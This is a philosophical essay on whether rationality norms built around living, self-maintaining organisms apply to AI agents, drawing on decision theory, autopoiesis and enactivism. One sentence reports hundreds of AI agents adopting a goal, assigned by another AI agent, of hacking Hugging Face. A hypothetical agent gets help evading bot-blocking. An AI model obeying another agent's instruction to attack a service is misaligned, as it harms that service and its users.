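# What rationality requires of artificial agents that have no need to keep themselves alive

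## What do rationality, need and artificial agency mean?

Theories of rationality set standards for what to believe given the evidence, what to do given those beliefs, and which preferences are consistent with each other. Philosophers, economists and psychologists developed these standards with humans in mind, and humans have to eat, keep warm and avoid injury to stay alive. Engineers now build systems that choose among actions without having to do any of this. Whether and why the same standards apply to these systems depends partly on what "rationality", "need" and "artificial agency" mean.

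A hungry bird can forage in a nearby hedge, where there is always a little food, or fly to a field that may hold plenty or nothing. A software agent told to repair a fault in a company's billing program faces a choice of the same form. It can apply a small patch that is sure to help somewhat, or rewrite the faulty part, which will cure the problem if the rewrite works and achieve nothing if it does not. Both can choose badly, and a bird that does so often enough starves. If the software agent chooses badly, the company's bills go out wrong, but nothing in the agent decays.

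### Three senses of rationality

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for this person to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps towards quitting. We can see that taking no steps is irrational without settling whether giving up smoking is worthwhile.

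Structural rationality means having beliefs, preferences and intentions that fit together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but both can see that the combination is irrational without knowing anything about his circumstances. The instrumental and structural senses overlap. For example, someone might intend to shop for groceries today and believe that this requires getting on a bike now, but not intend to get on the bike. That person has failed to take the means to an end, and their attitudes also don't fit together.

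Substantive rationality means responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons for having some ends and not others. A gambler who stakes his life savings on a horse race may have beliefs and intentions that fit together perfectly, but he fails to respond correctly to the strong reasons against the bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a more extreme case, in which a madman's strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and he knows which button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes cohere and his means suit his end. Philosophers who think reasons come from desires have to accept that he has reason to press it. Those who think reasons come from what is valuable, independently of anyone's desires, can deny this.

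Not everyone accepts all three senses. Some philosophers, including John Broome, reserve the word "rationality" for coherence and discuss reasons under another name. Others hold that instrumental rationality is the only practical kind, a view they trace to David Hume. The disagreement is partly about labels, but it matters for artificial agents. If rationality is only a matter of means and coherence, a machine with a goal and some information seems to have everything the standards require, wherever the goal came from. If rationality also includes having the right ends, someone has to explain what makes an end right for a machine, whereas for a living thing its needs are an obvious place to start.

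### Expected utility and the four axioms

Choices like the bird's and the software agent's involve uncertainty, and the standard theory of instrumental rationality under uncertainty is expected utility theory. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's utility, a number that measures how much the agent prefers it. According to the theory, the agent should choose the action with the highest total.

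The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a decision about an umbrella, and its numbers also work for the software agent. Suppose the patch is worth 5 for certain, while the rewrite is worth 10 if it works, which has probability 0.4, and 0 if it fails. The patch then has an expected utility of 5 and the rewrite has 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the agent should patch. If the patch is instead worth 4, a successful rewrite 8 and a failed one 2, the outcomes rank in the same order, but the rewrite's expected utility is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so the agent should rewrite. The theory's recommendation therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value as well as how they rank.

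The formula has no term for the agent's own survival, and the utilities do not have to reflect self-interest. A parent can prefer dying to letting a child die, and the theory treats that preference like any other.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following an earlier suggestion by Frank Ramsey, derived the distances between outcomes from preferences between lotteries. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and can choose either a certain trip to Bangkok or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If she finds the two equally good when the lottery gives Cardiff a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok sits at 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

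This procedure works only for preferences that are orderly enough to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the axioms and common doubts about them.

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them exactly equal. This is less innocent than it looks. It is questionable whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.
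- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs a modest gain. Many people would say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, though the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.
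- Independence: if the agent mixes two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, its preference between them stays as it was.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. In a draw with 100 tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble in which one ticket pays nothing, 33 tickets pay $2,500 and the other 66 pay $2,400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing in both options, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many of the same people now prefer the second. The switch violates independence because both options changed in the same way. The economist Maurice Allais devised the problem in the 1950s, and decision theorists still disagree about whether switching is a mistake.

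Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, like a temperature scale. An agent that satisfies the axioms therefore behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything.

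The theorem gives no reason why anyone should satisfy the axioms. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* makes this point against writers on AI safety who have read more into the theorem, noting that it makes no reference to loss or exploitation. Arguments that do, such as those from money pumps (series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards), rest on further assumptions that may be false. The theorem also doesn't restrict what the agent wants, so the madman at his button could satisfy the axioms. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using results of this family to test AI systems and warns that a system could pass every test even if its beliefs and its objective were both terrible.

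### Needs, desires and assigned goals

The bird differs from the software agent in how it stays in existence. Self-maintenance is the activity by which a system keeps rebuilding its own parts and processes, as a bird constantly does by turning food into tissue and heat. Viability is the range of internal conditions within which a system can continue to exist. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby made this idea precise by identifying an organism's "essential variables", such as temperature and hydration, and treating survival as staying inside a region of the space those variables define. A living thing is also precarious, meaning that it would fall apart if its own activity stopped.

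An organismic need is something a living thing must obtain or avoid to keep maintaining itself. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) use such needs to explain why it makes sense to say that a bacterium fails to move up a sugar gradient, but hardly any sense to say that a planet fails to follow its orbit. The bacterium's behaviour can be wrong because its continued existence depends on what it does.

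In ordinary speech "need" covers much more, as when we say a Ferrari needs new leather seats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a dispute about what such statements have in common. Brian Barry held that every claim of need is short for "needs this in order to do that", and that only the further end matters. David Wiggins replied that this is true of instrumental needs, where the end could be almost anything, but that there are also categorical needs. In those, the meaning of "need" fixes the end, which is that the person avoids being harmed.

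The software agent has needs in the instrumental sense. It needs a password to get into the billing system, but it no longer needs one if the company calls off the repair. The bird's need for food can't be removed by calling off a task. A follower of Barry could still object that the bird needs food only in order to survive, and ask why survival should count as an end for the bird rather than just a result of eating. This is a fair objection, and any theory that grounds rationality in life has to answer it.

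Needs are different from desires. Many small children do not want the food they need, and most people want things they do not need. A desire is an attitude, but a plant can need water without having any attitudes.

An assigned goal is one that a designer, trainer or user gave to a system. It guides behaviour as a desire does, but the system's existence need not depend on reaching it. Barandiaran and Egbert argue that the standards for artefacts have so far all come from outside the artefact. The same coffee machine can be broken for one purpose and fine for another, and nothing inside the machine determines which standard applies. They contrast these standards with ones that arise from a system's own organisation, and some philosophers call goals that arise this way intrinsic. A creature can have both kinds of goal. An employee who repairs billing software has an assigned goal and also needs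 to eat, while the software agent has only the assigned goal.

### Artificial agents and the external measure

An artificial agent is a built system whose choice of actions is well explained by goals and information, whether or not it is conscious. This deliberately minimal definition follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of describing a system as if it had beliefs and goals when this helps to predict what it will do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defends taking this stance toward current AI agents by remarking that when one books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Agency in this sense comes in degrees, with a chess engine having more than a thermostat, which has very little.

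The chess engine is an artificial agent of the oldest kind, a program with a written objective. A programmer defines winning in the code, where anyone can read it, and the program searches for moves that lead to a win.

In reinforcement learning the goal is harder to identify. The system tries actions, and a training procedure scores them with a numerical reward and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The designer specifies the reward but not the goal that the trained system ends up with. Levine points out that the trained system often does not pursue reward for its own sake, especially in conditions that differ from its training.

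To build a language-model agent, developers first train a neural network to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text. They then train it to follow instructions, to satisfy human preferences, to show a certain character and, by reinforcement learning, to solve mathematical and coding problems. With access to tools, the trained model can browse the web, run programs and carry out long projects. Levine reports that by May 2026 such systems succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. But Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms for coherent choice in language models, though markedly fewer when the models reasoned at greater length before answering.

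A language-model agent usually receives its goal as text at the start of a job, and the sender doesn't have to be human. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after another AI agent gave it to them. That agent had the role a user normally has, so the goal was still assigned.

In their usual form, none of these agents maintains itself. Technicians replace failed chips, and a power company supplies the electricity. If the business running the billing agent halts it halfway through the repair, the network's learned settings stay unchanged on a disk. The business can restart the agent a week later, which would be impossible with a bird.

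AI textbooks have long defined rationality in a way that fits such systems. On this definition, a rational agent always takes the action it can expect to do best on its performance measure, given everything it has perceived and whatever knowledge its makers built in. An agent that does badly through bad luck can therefore still be rational. The performance measure is the designer's statement of what counts as success, such as clean floors or correct bills. It is external to the agent, which can be rational whether or not success makes any difference to it.

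Researchers have loosened the definition in several ways, mostly because perfect choice takes too much computing. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) finds no agreed account across the field. Perfect rationality requires the agent to maximise expected utility with every action. Calculative rationality requires only that the agent would eventually find the best action, perhaps too late to use it. Bounded optimality requires the agent to do at least as well as any other agent with the same computing resources. Under each standard, someone still has to supply the measure of success.

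For language models, it is not obvious which measure to use. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that these models can look irrational because researchers test them against standards other than the ones that shaped their training. The billing agent could be judged by at least three measures: how well it predicts text, how much reward its later training would give it, and whether the company's bills come out right. The textbook definition works with any of them and offers no way to choose. The choice seems easier for the bird, because being a bird appears to determine one measure, which is whether it stays within its viable range.

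There are three ways to respond to this difference. First, the norms of rational choice and belief might apply to artificial agents unchanged, because they concern only how means, ends and beliefs relate, regardless of where the ends came from or whether the agent could die. Second, the norms might not apply to artificial agents. Calling the billing agent irrational would then be like calling a coffee machine bad, a convenient way of saying that it does not do what people want from it. Third, the norms might apply on a different basis, such as what it takes to be an agent at all, or the job that people have given the system. This new basis might not support all the same norms. For example, an artificial agent could be required to keep its plans consistent without being required to share a bird's caution about the far field.

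## Why would rationality depend on staying alive?

The bird has to keep itself alive and the billing agent does not, a difference that one tradition in philosophy and theoretical biology treats as fundamental. Its defenders argue that nothing can go well or badly for a system unless the system has to keep itself in existence, and that a system can act sensibly only if things can go well or badly for it. The argument has four steps.

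1. A living system is precarious: it would fall apart if its own activity stopped.
2. Some conditions therefore sustain the system and others destroy it.
3. The conditions that sustain it are good for the system itself, and those that destroy it are bad for it, whatever anyone else wants.
4. For such a system, acting well is first of all acting so as to continue.

The usual example is a bacterium such as *Escherichia coli*. It swims in a straight line, tumbles into a random new direction and swims on. It tumbles less often while the sugar around it is increasing, so it tends to drift towards sugar. The sugar fuels the chemistry that rebuilds the cell's membrane and the filaments it swims with. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium, a chemical that dissolves the membrane is bad for it, and swimming towards the sugar is the right thing for it to do, even though nobody assigned it this goal.

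If the argument is sound, no outcome is good or bad for the billing agent in this sense, because the agent doesn't rebuild itself.

Few would dispute that living things are precarious, or that sugar sustains bacteria and some chemicals kill them. It is harder to show that sugar is *good for* the bacterium, because, as David Hume pointed out, statements about how things are don't seem to entail how they ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert find a reply in Immanuel Kant, who looked for norms in the conditions that make a thing possible. In their example, if everyone lied all the time, nobody could communicate by talking, so truthfulness is a norm of conversation. In the same way, taking in food is a norm for the bacterium because it could not exist without food.

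### From self-production to adaptivity

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the argument much of its modern form in the 1960s. An organism has to keep acting to stay in existence because, unlike a stone, it persists by replacing its matter. In a passage that Barandiaran and Egbert quote, Jonas wrote of the organism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". He also thought complexity makes this condition more acute, because a more complex organism needs more from its environment and faces more threats from it.

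The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave "the system itself" a more precise meaning. In the early 1970s they introduced the term autopoiesis, meaning self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, including the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. A cell is autopoietic because its metabolism makes proteins and fats, the fats form a membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that metabolism can continue. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars, while people have to build and repair the factory.

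In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) draws the same conclusion from self-production as Jonas did. He holds that the primary goal of any organism is to keep producing itself, and remarks that "nobody told it to do so". He argues that a program always acts on behalf of someone else, even when its designers specify the objective very indirectly, through training data.

Autopoiesis is all or nothing, so the argument needs something more. A bacterium that is running out of sugar keeps producing itself until it stops. The concept separates living from dead but doesn't explain how the bacterium could be doing badly before it dies. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a theorist of cognition, pointed this out in 2005 and added a condition he called adaptivity. When an adaptive system gets close enough to the limits of its viability, it can detect whether its state is moving towards or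 away from them, and it acts to reverse the dangerous tendencies. *E. coli* does something like this when it tumbles more as the sugar concentration falls. With adaptivity, some states are better than others for a system that is still alive, and its behaviour can succeed or fail.

Christensen and Bickhard's *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* gives several reasons for explaining function by an organism's present organisation rather than by natural selection, which a biologist might think is the simpler explanation. On the selection view, developed by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, the heart's function is to pump blood because past selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, and a heart that doesn't pump is failing by that standard.

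One objection to Millikan's view that function depends on selection history is that an exact copy of an animal, assembled by accident, would have no such history. Its heart would have no function, as she accepts, although it would keep the copy alive just as well. Another objection is that selection favours traits that are useful to organisms, so usefulness must come before selection and cannot be a product of it. A third is that heart failure and mild short-sightedness both depart from what selection favoured, but heart failure kills, while a short-sighted monkey may get by with good hearing and attentive companions. Explaining why heart failure is so much worse requires looking at what it does to the animal now.

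This disagreement matters for artificial agents because they are more likely to meet one condition than the other. Training also selects some behaviours over others, so a machine could have a selection history, but it is much harder to find a machine whose organisation continually rebuilds itself.

People can agree that bacteria act well or badly but disagree about why. *Normativity, agency, and life* (2012) separates the "Scope Problem" of how widely standards for acting well or badly apply in nature from the "Ground Problem" of how those standards fit with everything else we know about nature. The paper argues that the standards apply to all living things and leaves the Ground Problem for later work.

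### A simulated metabolism

Barandiaran and Egbert used a computer simulation to try to show how the standards could arise from chemistry. They wanted to improve on Ashby's picture of a viable region with a sharp edge, because if crossing the edge means death, an organism can never make a mistake and recover from it.

Their simulated cell is extremely simple. One quantity, $[A]$, stands for the concentration of all the chemicals in its metabolism, and another, $[F]$, for the concentration of food. Two units of A combine with one unit of food to make three units of A. The reaction can also run backwards, and A constantly decays into waste. The concentration of A therefore changes at the rate

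$$\frac{d[A]}{dt} = -\frac{k_b[A]^3}{6} + \frac{k_f[F][A]^2}{2} - k_d[A]$$

where the three terms represent the backward reaction, the production of new A from food, and decay. The constants are $k_b = 0.45$, $k_f = 1$ and $k_d = 1$.

The rate at which the cell produces A depends on the square of $[A]$, so a cell with little A makes it too slowly to keep up with decay. When the food level is 1.4, for example, $[A]$ settles at 7.57 if it starts above about 1.76 and falls to zero if it starts below that. If the food level stays below about 1.1, $[A]$ falls to zero wherever it starts. These thresholds follow from the reactions and their rates, so nobody has to add a rule for when the cell dies.

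The living cell can be in one of three regions:

- In the viable region, it will stay alive if the food level stays as it is.
- In the precarious region, it will die if the food level stays as it is, but a sufficient rise would save it.
- In the terminal region, no achievable rise would save it, perhaps because its membrane lets food in too slowly.

"Precarious" has a narrower meaning in "precarious region" than it does in general. A cell in the viable region would also fall apart if its chemistry stopped, but it is in no danger at the current food level.

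Barandiaran and Egbert then calculated, for each point in the precarious region, the smallest steady rise in food that would bring the cell back to viability in time. They call this pattern the normative field. A cell with plenty of A in a poor environment needs only a small rise because it has time to recover, while a cell low on both A and food needs a large one. They define behaviour as following the norm if its effects correlate positively with this field. In the simulation, that means moving to where there is more food when the cell needs more.

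To see how such behaviour works out, they gave the cell the run-and-tumble swimming of *E. coli* and made its sense of the food level slightly unreliable. They describe three typical cells, which started at different distances from the richest spot. One set off slightly in the wrong direction, turned towards the food too late and died. Another survived two mistakes: it began in the precarious region, headed towards the food, strayed away, reached the viable region, left it again and finally returned for good. The third stayed alive within the viable region.

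In a simpler version, the cell always swam straight towards the food. This let it survive from more starting conditions, but in some it was too far away or too depleted to reach the food in time. A cell in one of those conditions still follows the norm as it swims, even though it has no chance of surviving, just as the textbook rational agent can choose well and be unlucky.

The simulated cell senses only food, and its behaviour does not depend on the state of its metabolism. It can follow the norm because in its world more food is always better. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that such a system follows its norms blindly, and suggest that full agency may require the metabolism to influence the behaviour. They also emphasise that the norm consists of facts about what would happen to the cell under various conditions, and is not a mechanism inside it. The simulation therefore gives a way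 to measure better and worse if continuing to exist counts as success, which still assumes that what sustains a system is good for it.

### An organism with one need

The simulated cell finds food without calculating the value of anything. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, suspected that much sensible choice requires similarly little calculation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he included properties of the choosing organism in the definition of rational behaviour. The sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), turns to the environment and describes an organism whose only need is food.

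The organism wanders through a maze of branching paths. A few of the branch points, scattered at random, have a meal on them. Its chances depend on four quantities:

- $p$, the proportion of branch points that have food
- $d$, the number of paths that lead on from each branch point
- $v$, the number of moves ahead that the organism can see
- $H$, the number of moves it can make between meals without starving

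The organism explores at random until it sees food, and then goes to it and eats. Each move brings $d^v$ new branch points into view, and the probability that none of them has food is $(1-p)^{d^v}$. After seeing a meal the organism needs $v$ moves to reach it, so it has to see one within $H - v$ moves. The probability that it starves before its next meal is therefore

$$Q = (1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^{v}}$$

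and its probability of surviving is $1 - Q$.

Suppose an organism searches for food along branching paths. Only one branch point in 10,000 has food, and ten paths lead on from each point. The organism can see three moves ahead and go 103 moves without eating. Each move reveals 1,000 new points, and it has 100 moves in which to spot a meal, since it needs the last three to reach it. Its chance of starving is about 1 in 22,000. If it could see only two moves ahead, the chance would be more than one in three. Until the organism sees food, it has no reason to prefer one path to another, so seeing slightly farther can help it more than any amount of deliberation about which way to turn.

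Expected utility theory requires an agent to know how far apart outcomes are in value, whereas Simon's organism only has to tell food from no food. It can store a limited amount of energy, so a meal that keeps it going is good enough, and it doesn't need to know how much better a feast would be. Simon called this kind of choice "satisficing", as opposed to optimising. An organism with several needs can do the same by searching for whatever it is running short of. It doesn't have to work out how much water a meal is worth, so long as the environment is rich enough to leave time for both. Simon's memoir, *Models of My Life*, describes the 1956 model as showing how an organism could "meet a multiplicity of needs and wants at a satisfactory level" and survive.

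Simon's organism chooses by a threshold for what is good enough, which its need sets. An observer could assign 1 to survival and 0 to starvation and describe the organism as maximising expected utility, and biologists have derived more elaborate utility functions from survival and reproduction. But the organism would not use these numbers to choose. The billing agent has no threshold set by need, so the company has to decide how accurate the bills must be before the agent can stop.

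### Defining rationality by self-maintenance

Simon showed that a simple organism could survive without much calculation, but he did not define rationality as whatever promotes survival. Several more recent theories tie rationality to survival much more closely.

The philosopher Clifford Hooker traces human reason back to the capacities of organisms. His *Interaction and Bio-Cognitive Order* describes an approach that begins with single cells and explains more complex creatures by their growing ability to modify how they regulate their own interactions. Hooker (2011), in *Rationality as effective organisation of interaction and its naturalist framework*, presents reason as a collection of processes by which finite and fallible creatures improve, both individually and together. On this approach, a scientist who revises a theory is doing a far more elaborate version of what a bacterium does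 when it corrects its course, and even our knowledge of the norms of reason develops this way. But Hooker measures improvement against epistemic values, which concern knowledge. So although his theory explains how reason arose from life, it is less clear that reason should be judged by whether it keeps the reasoner alive.

In *Reconceiving Rationality*, Rolla (2019) makes the connection explicit. As a radical enactivist, he explains basic perception and action without assuming that the organism has internal representations of the world. Rationality usually seems to involve reasoning, which involves representations, so Rolla separates rationality from reasoning. He holds that an organism acts rationally insofar as it keeps interacting proficiently with its environment by coordinating its abilities to suit the circumstances, even if it has no reasons in mind.

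He gives the example of an overheated mammal. If there is a cool pool nearby, it is rational to get in, but if the water is boiling, the animal should look for shade. An animal that can do either, depending on the situation, is more rational than one that can only head for water. A maximally rational organism would act to prevent its own death in every possible situation, while a minimally rational one would be critically vulnerable to any change.

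Rolla argues for separating rationality from reasoning, and cites a study of fishermen in northern Wisconsin by Douglas Medin and colleagues. Menominee fishermen tended to group fish by where they live and feed, and European-American fishermen by body type. The groups also reasoned differently about which fish were likely to share a disease. Yet they fished in the same area with the same methods, and nothing suggested that either group was better at catching fish. The study is only modest evidence for Rolla's view, because it shows that people can reason differently and cope equally well, but not that being rational consists in coping. Rolla himself says that enactivists could keep the traditional view.

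Rolla's theory is nevertheless quite close to ordinary instrumental rationality. Its only general rule is to achieve one's ends more efficiently, but he differs on which things the rule applies to. He argues that a Roomba robot vacuum does not act rationally, however well it gets around the furniture, because its designers set the norms it follows and so it is not an agent. He says much the same about an imaginary machine that produces reasonable beliefs by a fixed series of truth-preserving steps. The machine would not be reasoning, even if its outputs met every standard of logic.

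In *Entropy, Computing and Rationality*, Pineda (2020) proposes that a computing agent is rational to the degree that its actions allow it to survive and improve its living conditions, and those of other agents around it, in the short, middle and long term. He considers behaviour that harms the agent or its environment irrational. He contrasts this standard with AI pioneer Allen Newell's "principle of rationality", which requires only that an agent choose actions it knows will lead to its goals.

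Pineda keeps part of the standard theory of choice. He thinks the best decision balances the value of an action against the uncertainty about whether the agent can carry it out. But he also requires the agent's intentions to reflect its own needs and desires. The billing agent can balance value against uncertainty very well, but it doesn't meet this second requirement because the value it weighs is value to the company.

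Unlike the other theories, Pineda's holds that a genuine decision needs some indeterminacy in the machinery that makes it. An agent with too little behaves obsessively or by stereotype, and one with too much cannot focus. By this standard, he judges the decisions of his own service robot, Golem-III, to be largely predetermined, because the only unpredictability comes from its surroundings. He does not require an agent to produce its own parts, so his principle leaves more room for rational machines than Rolla's does. In particular, it might apply to learning agents designed to keep internal variables within bounds.

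### Picking out what matters

The billing agent chose between a patch and a rewrite using a list of options and outcomes. Someone had already decided what was relevant enough to include and had left out details such as the colour of the office walls. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that living things have to determine what is relevant for themselves before they can infer anything, and that they can do this only because they are alive.

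Jaeger and colleagues borrow a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, someone has specified all the possibilities in advance, as in chess. In a large world, problems are vague, clues are scarce and often misleading, and new situations keep coming up. Organisms live in a large world. They must turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones, which involves picking out the few features of a situation that matter from countless others. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization.

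No feature is relevant in every situation, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment. A rule that listed the relevant features would therefore fail as soon as circumstances changed. Jaeger and colleagues say the alternative is a process in which strategies compete, and which shifts between them according to how well things are going. They compare it to natural selection, in which different ways of surviving compete within a population.

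Jaeger and colleagues argue that an agent must be alive to judge what is relevant to it. Something is relevant to an agent if it helps or hinders the agent's goals. The agent therefore needs goals of its own, some ability to anticipate the results of its actions, and the motivation to pursue its goals. Jaeger and colleagues trace the goals to self-manufacture, since the right thing for an organism to do is, at a minimum, what keeps it alive. They trace the motivation to precariousness, the danger of falling apart. Engineers can imitate motivation from outside, they say, but a system in no such danger has none of its own. They conclude that algorithms never encounter the problem of relevance, rather than solving it badly.

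A language-model agent that completes a software task lasting many hours has to find the few relevant files among thousands, interpret vague instructions and drop approaches that are not working. This success would count against the claim that rationality depends on staying alive if the claim were a prediction about what machines can do. Jaeger calls such achievements mimicry, however impressive they are. The claim that remains is about whom things matter to. The billing agent can find the relevant line of code, but on this view the line matters to the company and its customers, and nothing matters to the agent.

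### Three conditions for agency

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the organism-centred account to language models in detail, using three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 as jointly necessary and sufficient for agency.

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so distinguishes itself from its environment.
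- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its interactions with the environment and does not merely undergo them.
- Normativity: the system regulates those interactions according to norms that come from its own conditions of viability.

The bacterium meets all three. It builds its own membrane and metabolism, it moves itself by swimming, and its need for sugar makes some directions better than others. Interactional asymmetry rules out cases where the right thing happens to a system without the system doing anything. For example, when a nurse looks after a patient, the nurse's actions, not the patient's, meet the patient's needs.

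These conditions do not strictly require a metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros think that a person is also a network of habits that sustains itself, because acting on a habit strengthens it. Someone who identifies as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right even though no biological need depends on it. The norms here come from maintaining an identity. This explains how human goals can go far beyond survival, and it leaves open the possibility that a non-living agent could sustain itself in some other way.

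In their view, language models do not meet the requirement of individuality. People create and maintain the models, and the models' own activity contributes nothing to their continued existence. It is also unclear what the individual would be. Candidates include the text being processed, the fixed set of mathematical operations that transforms it, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

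Language models also fail on normativity, because they are not precarious and the measure of error that shapes them in training comes entirely from outside. Barandiaran and Almendros also cite as evidence that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier output if someone asks, but never notices them otherwise. This evidence is now weaker, because models trained to reason at length often correct themselves without prompting. But they learned to do that in training too, so the argument that their standard of error comes from outside is unaffected.

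The evidence on interactional asymmetry is mixed. A bare language model responds only when it receives a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to guide himself with notes and photographs. But a model's output becomes part of its next input, and developers have added memory, planning and tools. These additions let the system set its own intermediate steps and partly direct what happens next. The billing agent, which might work for hours on a single instruction, is much closer to being the source of its behaviour than a chatbot answering one question.

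Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are automata that can take part in conversation, and describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". Such a system's behavior can have the structure of purposeful action because the system learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes. They accept that philosophers who explain the mind as information processing can call it an agent, and it would also count as one on the minimal definition that follows Dennett. They claim that when the billing agent makes a mistake, it falls short of the company's standards and not of any standards of its own.

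## Can something that does not keep itself alive have goals of its own?

On the organism-centred account, the billing agent has no standards of its own. This conclusion depends on the premise that a system's goals are its own, rather than its users', only if they come from self-maintenance. Living things raise problems for this premise, and on rival theories, goals come from design, training or interpretation.

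### Sacrifice, truth and origins

A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. A soldier may throw himself on a grenade to protect others. A patient with a painful terminal illness may, after careful thought, refuse treatment that would add a few months of life. If acting well is first of all acting to stay alive, all three act badly, which is especially hard to believe about the patient.

Defenders can account for the bee by counting more than her own survival as continuation. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces value to self-production but describes the basic biological value as fitness, which includes growth and reproduction as well as survival. The bee's death protects a hive full of her relatives. But stinging does not sustain the processes that keep the bee herself alive, so on this reply her norm no longer comes from her own continuation.

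For humans, Heylighen relies on what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that rule out a bad action before natural selection can eliminate the organism that takes it. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. People also have more abstract selectors, such as beliefs and social norms, which they can use to choose goals far beyond their present situation. Barandiaran and Almendros could add that the soldier is maintaining an identity, even though his body won't survive.

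These replies explain how a living thing could come to have a goal that kills it. Anyone who gives them also concedes that such a goal can be the person's own. They could still claim that only living things can have goals of any kind, but they would need a new argument, because the original reason for believing this was the link between goals and staying alive.

The rules of evidence also seem to require more than survival does. Suppose an animal hears a rustle that has a 5 per cent chance of being a predator. Running away does it 1 unit of harm and being caught does 1,000, so staying put has an expected harm of 50 and the animal should run. It will survive equally well whether it thinks there is probably nothing there and runs to be safe, or is wrongly certain that there is a predator, but the evidence supports only the first belief. Heylighen himself cites a theory that evolution made humans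 too quick to detect agents because missing a predator is so much worse than a false alarm.

A defender can answer that accuracy helps in the long run. An animal that knows the chance is 5 per cent can also choose well when it has more to lose by running, for example when it is starving and has just found a meal. This explains well why animals are fairly accurate about predators and food, but it doesn't explain why a proof about infinite sets has to be valid, or why Ravi is irrational to hold contradictory beliefs about taxes when the contradiction doesn't threaten his life.

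A related objection is that the origin of a capacity doesn't settle which standards apply to it. Perhaps people first learned to count to keep track of their animals, but nobody judges a proof in number theory by whether it helps with that. Defenders who follow Jonas or Di Paolo can reply that they are talking about how an organism works now, whatever its history. This is a fair reply, but the patient is still a problem for it, because his refusal does nothing to sustain him now. Heylighen can't use this reply so easily, because natural selection is part of his account. The objection is also awkward for anyone who thinks that machines get their goals from their training.

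### Survival as one goal among others

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) describe survival as "just a difficult and long-spanning goal". They argue that organisms needed intelligence because a complicated, changing physical world makes staying alive hard, and that a hard enough goal in a complicated enough digital environment would need intelligence too.

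On this account, a motivated agent has to rank some states of the world above others. A system that only predicts text has no such ranking, because it treats every word as one more item in a pattern. The ranking has to come from grounding, which means tying symbols to things outside them. A living body is one source of grounding, but human feedback can also make some of a model's answers better than others.

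Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that runs on a server, browses the internet and writes its own tools. A cooperative human sets its goals and helps with tasks such as getting past websites that block bots. If it is told to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time, the agent might sell code fixes, compare the returns from different kinds of work and do more of whatever pays best. They assume that computing and energy cost it essentially nothing, so it doesn't need to earn money to keep running.

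The example makes it plausible that an agent without needs could be intelligent. It is less helpful for deciding whether the agent's goals are its own, because the human chose them. Ma and Narayanan accept that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only does as instructed could count as intelligent. A defender of the organism-centred account might agree, but argue that an algorithm that doesn't care about anything has no goals of its own.

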